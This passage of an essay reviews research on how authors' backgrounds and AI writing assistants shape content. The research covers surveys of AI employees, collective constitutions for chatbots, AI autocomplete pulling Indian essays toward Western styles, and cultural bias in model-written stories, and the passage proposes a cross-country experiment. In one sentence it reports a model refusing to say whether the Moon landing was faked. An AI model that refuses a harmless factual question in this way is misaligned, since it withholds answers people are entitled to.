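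The researchers entered each person's answers into an economic model to get an implied growth rate for the United States in 2030. The median rate was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for employees, PyTorchKR reports. The employees' figure is close to the 20% a year that Amodei called a dream scenario for poor countries. An employee who expects such growth could describe enormous abundance simply as a forecast, without valuing consumption more than the public does.

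That offers another explanation for the Californian scenarios besides culture and salesmanship, though it isn't fully separate from them, because people with high expectations are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and employees who own shares gain if those expectations come true. But the pattern isn't limited to one company. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 73% of AI experts and 23% of the American public were positive about AI's effect on jobs. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, discussed the same divide with the podcast host Wiblin, who summarized it as "night and day".

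The 52-point gap between staff and the public over a Nobel-level discovery is almost as wide as the 58-point gap between Chinese respondents and European Americans over whether AI should have feelings. Distance from the industry can therefore matter about as much as nationality, although the first gap is about what people expect AI to be able to do and the second is about what they want it to be like. Asking AI engineers in San Francisco and Beijing both sets of questions would show whether they have similar wishes as well as similar expectations.

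The survey of 51,993 Americans provides a partial test, because its results separate out the 6% who used AI every day both at work and at home. They were less worried than the general public about every harm listed, trusted AI companies more and were less inclined to slow AI down. But 74% of them wanted the government involved, compared with 71% of all Americans.

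## Experiments on whether different authors write different content

A survey can show that people in two countries want different things from AI, but those people might still write about similar futures. The best evidence on whether authors' backgrounds affect what they write comes from other kinds of text: novels, rules for chatbots, short essays and emails. The largest study is about gender, which is relevant because no woman wrote any of the twelve best-known scenarios.

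### Novelists and their characters

Underwood, Bamman and Lee (2018), in *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction*, used software to analyse about 104,000 works of fiction, most of them from 1780 to 2007. The software collected the verbs, adjectives and possessions attached to each named character. In books by men, between a quarter and a third of these words described women, while in books by women the share was much closer to half. This gap was fairly stable for two hundred years.

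Women wrote roughly half of fiction titles in 1850 and a quarter in 1950, so both female authors and female characters became less common on library shelves. But the figures show only a correlation, which could have other causes. If publishers wanted westerns from men and domestic novels from women, the westerns would have had few female characters whoever wrote them. The researchers left open how much changes in genre contributed. They also found that women became less prominent between 1850 and 1960 even in books by women, which the author's gender can't explain.

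Authorship was much harder to detect in how writers described a character. Underwood and colleagues balanced the numbers of male and female characters and gave a statistical model about 54 words on one character at a time. It guessed the author's gender correctly 57.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. If scenarios of the future follow the same pattern, new authors would change who appears in them more than how the text describes those people.

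### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, ran an experiment that came closer to changing only the author. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing between possible answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults wrote an alternative constitution.

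The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Moderators removed duplicates and irrelevant or offensive statements, leaving 275. Software sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scored 0.72, just below the required 0.723.

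The public's constitution and the company's shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. It also mostly described what an AI should do, while the company's focused more on what an AI should avoid.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well in language and mathematics, and neither was closer than the other to conservatives or liberals. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

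New authors wrote a partly different text, and that text modestly changed a model's behaviour. The procedure probably made the two constitutions more alike, because seven of the 21 example statements came directly from the company's principles and the scoring rule removed ideas that either group disliked. A scenario writer, by contrast, can include ideas without anyone's approval. People may also agree more easily on whether a chatbot should be honest than on who should own the machines.

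All the participants in that experiment were American. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of whom were in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to sensitive prompts. A model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's own rules, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals and postponed or rejected others.

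These participants acted more as reviewers than as authors, because OpenAI chose the prompts and its models wrote the answers. They all also had to read English. The 80% is an average over all participants, so it can't show whether Kenyans and Americans objected to different rules.

### Indian essays with an American assistant

Recruiting new authors may have little effect if they all write with the same AI. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had all lived in one country their whole lives. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers chose the email to bring out values people don't usually state.

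As they typed, 36 Indians and 29 Americans, chosen at random from the participants, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. The others wrote unaided. The suggestions made up 53% of the text in the Indians' essays and 42% in the Americans'. Indians also changed suggestions in slightly more of their essays, perhaps because the suggestions suited them less well. When Indians wrote about food, the first suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and when they wrote about festivals, it was always Christmas.

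| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American essays (identical = 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy of a program that guessed the writer's country | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, for the emails alone | 82.9% | 60% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 54% | 44% |
| Indians who chose Christmas | 12.5% | 13.9% |

Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's AI-assisted essays with the other group's unaided ones to find out which group had moved toward the other. Using AI brought the Indians 0.22 standard deviations closer to the Americans' unaided style, and the Americans 0.12 closer to the Indians'. Both shifts are small. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the convergence, since AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

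The content changed as well. One Indian who wrote about Diwali unaided described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and honouring cows. Another, who used AI, described family gatherings, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". No Indian who wrote unaided chose sushi as a favourite food, but three who used AI did. These counts are too small to show that AI changed anyone's preferences.

The statistics also make the convergence look more certain than it is. The researchers compared every Indian essay with every American essay on the same topic, which turned 472 essays into almost 7,000 pairs, and their test treated the pairs as independent. The program's accuracy is easier to interpret. It could still recognise the country of most writers who used AI when it had all four topics, but on the emails it did little better than always guessing "Indian", which would have been right 55% of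 the time.

A scenario gives its author many more choices than a request for leave does, so more of the author's background might remain in the text. But nobody has lived in a society with AGI, so scenario writers may have no habits to draw on, as people do when they describe how they celebrate Diwali. They might therefore find it harder to resist a suggested basic income or personal assistant than a suggestion of pizza as their favorite food.

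### Edits that change an argument

AI can also change the position an author takes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Heavy users' essays were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

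The researchers avoided this problem in a second test, which used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. They gave three AI models the essays with a human expert's comments and asked for various kinds of revision. All three moved the essays in a similar direction, whereas the students' own revisions had been smaller and more varied. The models changed the meaning even when asked to correct only the grammar.

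One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". After a grammar edit, the conclusion became that America was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently enough "to truly reap their advantages". If a scenario writer doubts that AGI will be good for her country, a grammar edit could similarly remove that doubt from her text without her asking for help with her ideas.

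### What models write by themselves

If one assistant makes authors more alike, switching to an assistant from another country may not solve the problem. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave the same psychological questions to OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE, in English and in Chinese. Both models gave more independent answers in English and more interdependent ones in Chinese. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* gives an example involving insurance slogans. GPT favoured "Your future, your peace of mind" in English and "Your family's future, your promise" in Chinese.

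*The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025) retested the idea on eight models, four American and four Chinese, with many more questions. Language changed a few models' answers on particular tasks, but neither language nor the models' country of origin had a consistent effect overall. The retest couldn't reuse the original questions because they were unavailable. In one experiment, the models had to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages, which could have hidden a difference.

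The effect of language on these psychological scales is therefore uncertain, but its effect on political answers may be clearer. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* that researchers had found GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Such a difference could affect who governs in a scenario. But these findings don't suggest that a Chinese model asked for a story in English would write a distinctively Chinese future.

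Models may also write different futures for different people. In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot to finish two stories, and varied only the main character's name. The character gets out of bed in one story and collects a South African school-leaving certificate in the other. With twelve names, this produced 96 stories.

Characters with Black African names tended to live in poor areas and hope to escape hardship, and their families had often made sacrifices for them. ChatGPT's Mthokozisi, for example, has a notebook of goals that "sometimes felt impossibly big". Characters with Afrikaner names had plans, such as the timetable ChatGPT's Schalk has for joining the engineering society. The models also tended to write about projects when the character was a man and feelings when the character was a woman.

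McKenna and Tshuma also asked each model the same four questions about economic development. The models mostly repeated the standard advice of international agencies and left out African theorists who blame poverty on colonial extraction. The economist Dambisa Moyo, one of Andreessen's "patron saints", appeared in one of the 16 answers, as an example of the debate over aid.

The two researchers call their work exploratory. Each model wrote only one story for each name and opening, and the researchers knew the names when they interpreted the stories. Some comparisons change race and gender together. Even so, the pattern is similar to the one in the Californian scenarios, in which people in rich countries make plans and people in poor countries receive help.

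### Remedies

Supplying models with missing cultural facts may not be enough. *TALES* (2025), a study of cultural misrepresentation in AI-written stories, found that models made cultural errors even when they had the relevant knowledge. Information about the user sometimes helps. When Sioux McKenna used her own name in a story without logging in, ChatGPT put the character in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When she logged in, the character became a South African researcher who drinks rooibos tea.

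A user can also tell the model which culture to represent. Lu and colleagues found that asking a model in English to play a Chinese person made its answers closer to those it gives in Chinese. But such an instruction can introduce a stereotype, as the African names seem to have done.

The best evidence for a remedy comes from *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three difficult emails to a boss in their own language. They wrote the first unaided. For the other two, they received AI drafts, one direct and one indirect and apologetic, in random order. The researchers counted polite and indirect expressions per 100 words.

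Writing unaided, Japanese participants used more of these expressions than Americans did. The direct draft lowered the Japanese count by 3.70, while the indirect draft, which suited Japanese habits, changed it by only 0.23. For Americans, the indirect draft raised the count by 4.90 and the direct draft changed it by 0.53. A draft that matches the writer's culture thus preserves the average difference between the two countries. The sizes of the changes caused by mismatched drafts are less informative because the researchers chose drafts that contrasted strongly.

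Matching did much less to preserve individual styles. On average, more than 85% of the words in the final emails came from the AI draft. People's unaided style barely predicted the style of those emails, partly because one short email is a poor measure of anyone's style. Still, an assistant with a "Japanese" setting could keep Japanese writing different from American writing while making Japanese writers more like one another.

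Developers of fiction tools face the same difficulty. *Fabula* (2026) describes a story-writing assistant whose developers left Western examples out of its instructions and didn't impose a fixed plot structure. They still had it plan stories in scenes and smaller "beats", and they acknowledge that this introduces a Western bias.

### A study that could settle the question

None of these experiments asked people to describe life after AGI. A future experiment could use this brief: "For ten years, machines have been able to do nearly all intellectual work, and things have gone well. Describe an ordinary day, and explain how this society works." Unlike Anthropic's question to Claude users, this wording doesn't invite personal wishes, and unlike the worldbuilding contest's rules, it doesn't mention GDP or the great powers. Participants who reject the premise could explain why instead, and the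 researchers would count those answers as results.

The authors could come from the United States, India, Kenya and Brazil, with the groups matched for age, education and writing experience. Half of each country's authors would work for technology companies, which would help separate the industry's influence from the country's. Recruiting only online would be a mistake, because OpenAI reported that some teams it had funded to collect public views found online recruits unusually optimistic about AI.

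Each author would write about 1,000 words unaided, in the language of their choice, and later write a second text with an AI assistant. One text would follow a young person's day and the other an old person's, in random order. The unaided text has to come first because ideas from the assistant could carry over. Supervisors would need to watch for secret use of AI. Practice may also change the second text, but this would distort the comparison between countries only if its effect differed between them.

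Human translators would translate all the texts into one language, and editors would replace the names of people, places, foods and currencies. Two readers would then score each text without knowing who wrote it or whether AI had helped. They would also guess the author's country. If they often guessed correctly, that would show that the translation and editing had not hidden it.

Readers would score each text on the four questions. They could record whether people in it get things by buying them, from the state or through family duty, who can overrule whom, and which groups act and which only receive help. The main measure, chosen in advance, could be the share of good things in the text that people enjoy together or owe to one another. Authors would also take the picture test of the self that Ge and colleagues used, to show whether those who see themselves as more interdependent write different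 futures.

The number of authors depends on the size of the difference the researchers want to detect. For two countries, the standard formula is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here n is the number of authors in each country and d is the difference between the countries' average scores, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The gap between European American and Chinese ratings of control over AI was about half a standard deviation. Detecting a gap that size in the scenarios would require 63 authors per country.

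Finding out whether AI narrows the gap takes many more people. Suppose it cuts a gap of 0.5 to 0.25. The researchers then have to detect a change of 0.25 between two differences, each with its own random error. If each author writes both texts, the formula becomes:

n = 4 × (1 − r) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.25²

The correlation r measures how closely an author's two scores go together. A plausible guess is 0.5, which a pilot study could check.

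| Aim | Authors per country | Total for two countries |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a gap of 0.5 in unaided texts | 63 | 126 |
| Detect a gap of 0.3 in unaided texts | 175 | 350 |
| Detect AI halving a gap of 0.5, with two texts per author | 251 | 502 |
| The same, with separate authors for aided and unaided texts | 1,004 | 2,008 |
| Detect AI removing a quarter of a gap of 0.5, with two texts per author | 1,004 | 2,008 |

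With two texts per author, a study of four countries would need 1,004 authors to detect a halving of the gap. If two people read each of the 2,008 texts and spent 15 minutes on each, the reading would take 1,004 hours. Comparing all six pairs of countries would require a stricter test and about 55% more authors.

If technology workers in Nairobi, writing without AI, wrote more like technology workers in San Francisco than like other Kenyans, that would suggest that industry influences the content more than country does. The opposite result would suggest that country matters more. If texts from different countries differed only when written without AI, recruiting authors from more countries would add little variety to published scenarios unless those authors wrote without the AI assistant or used a different one.
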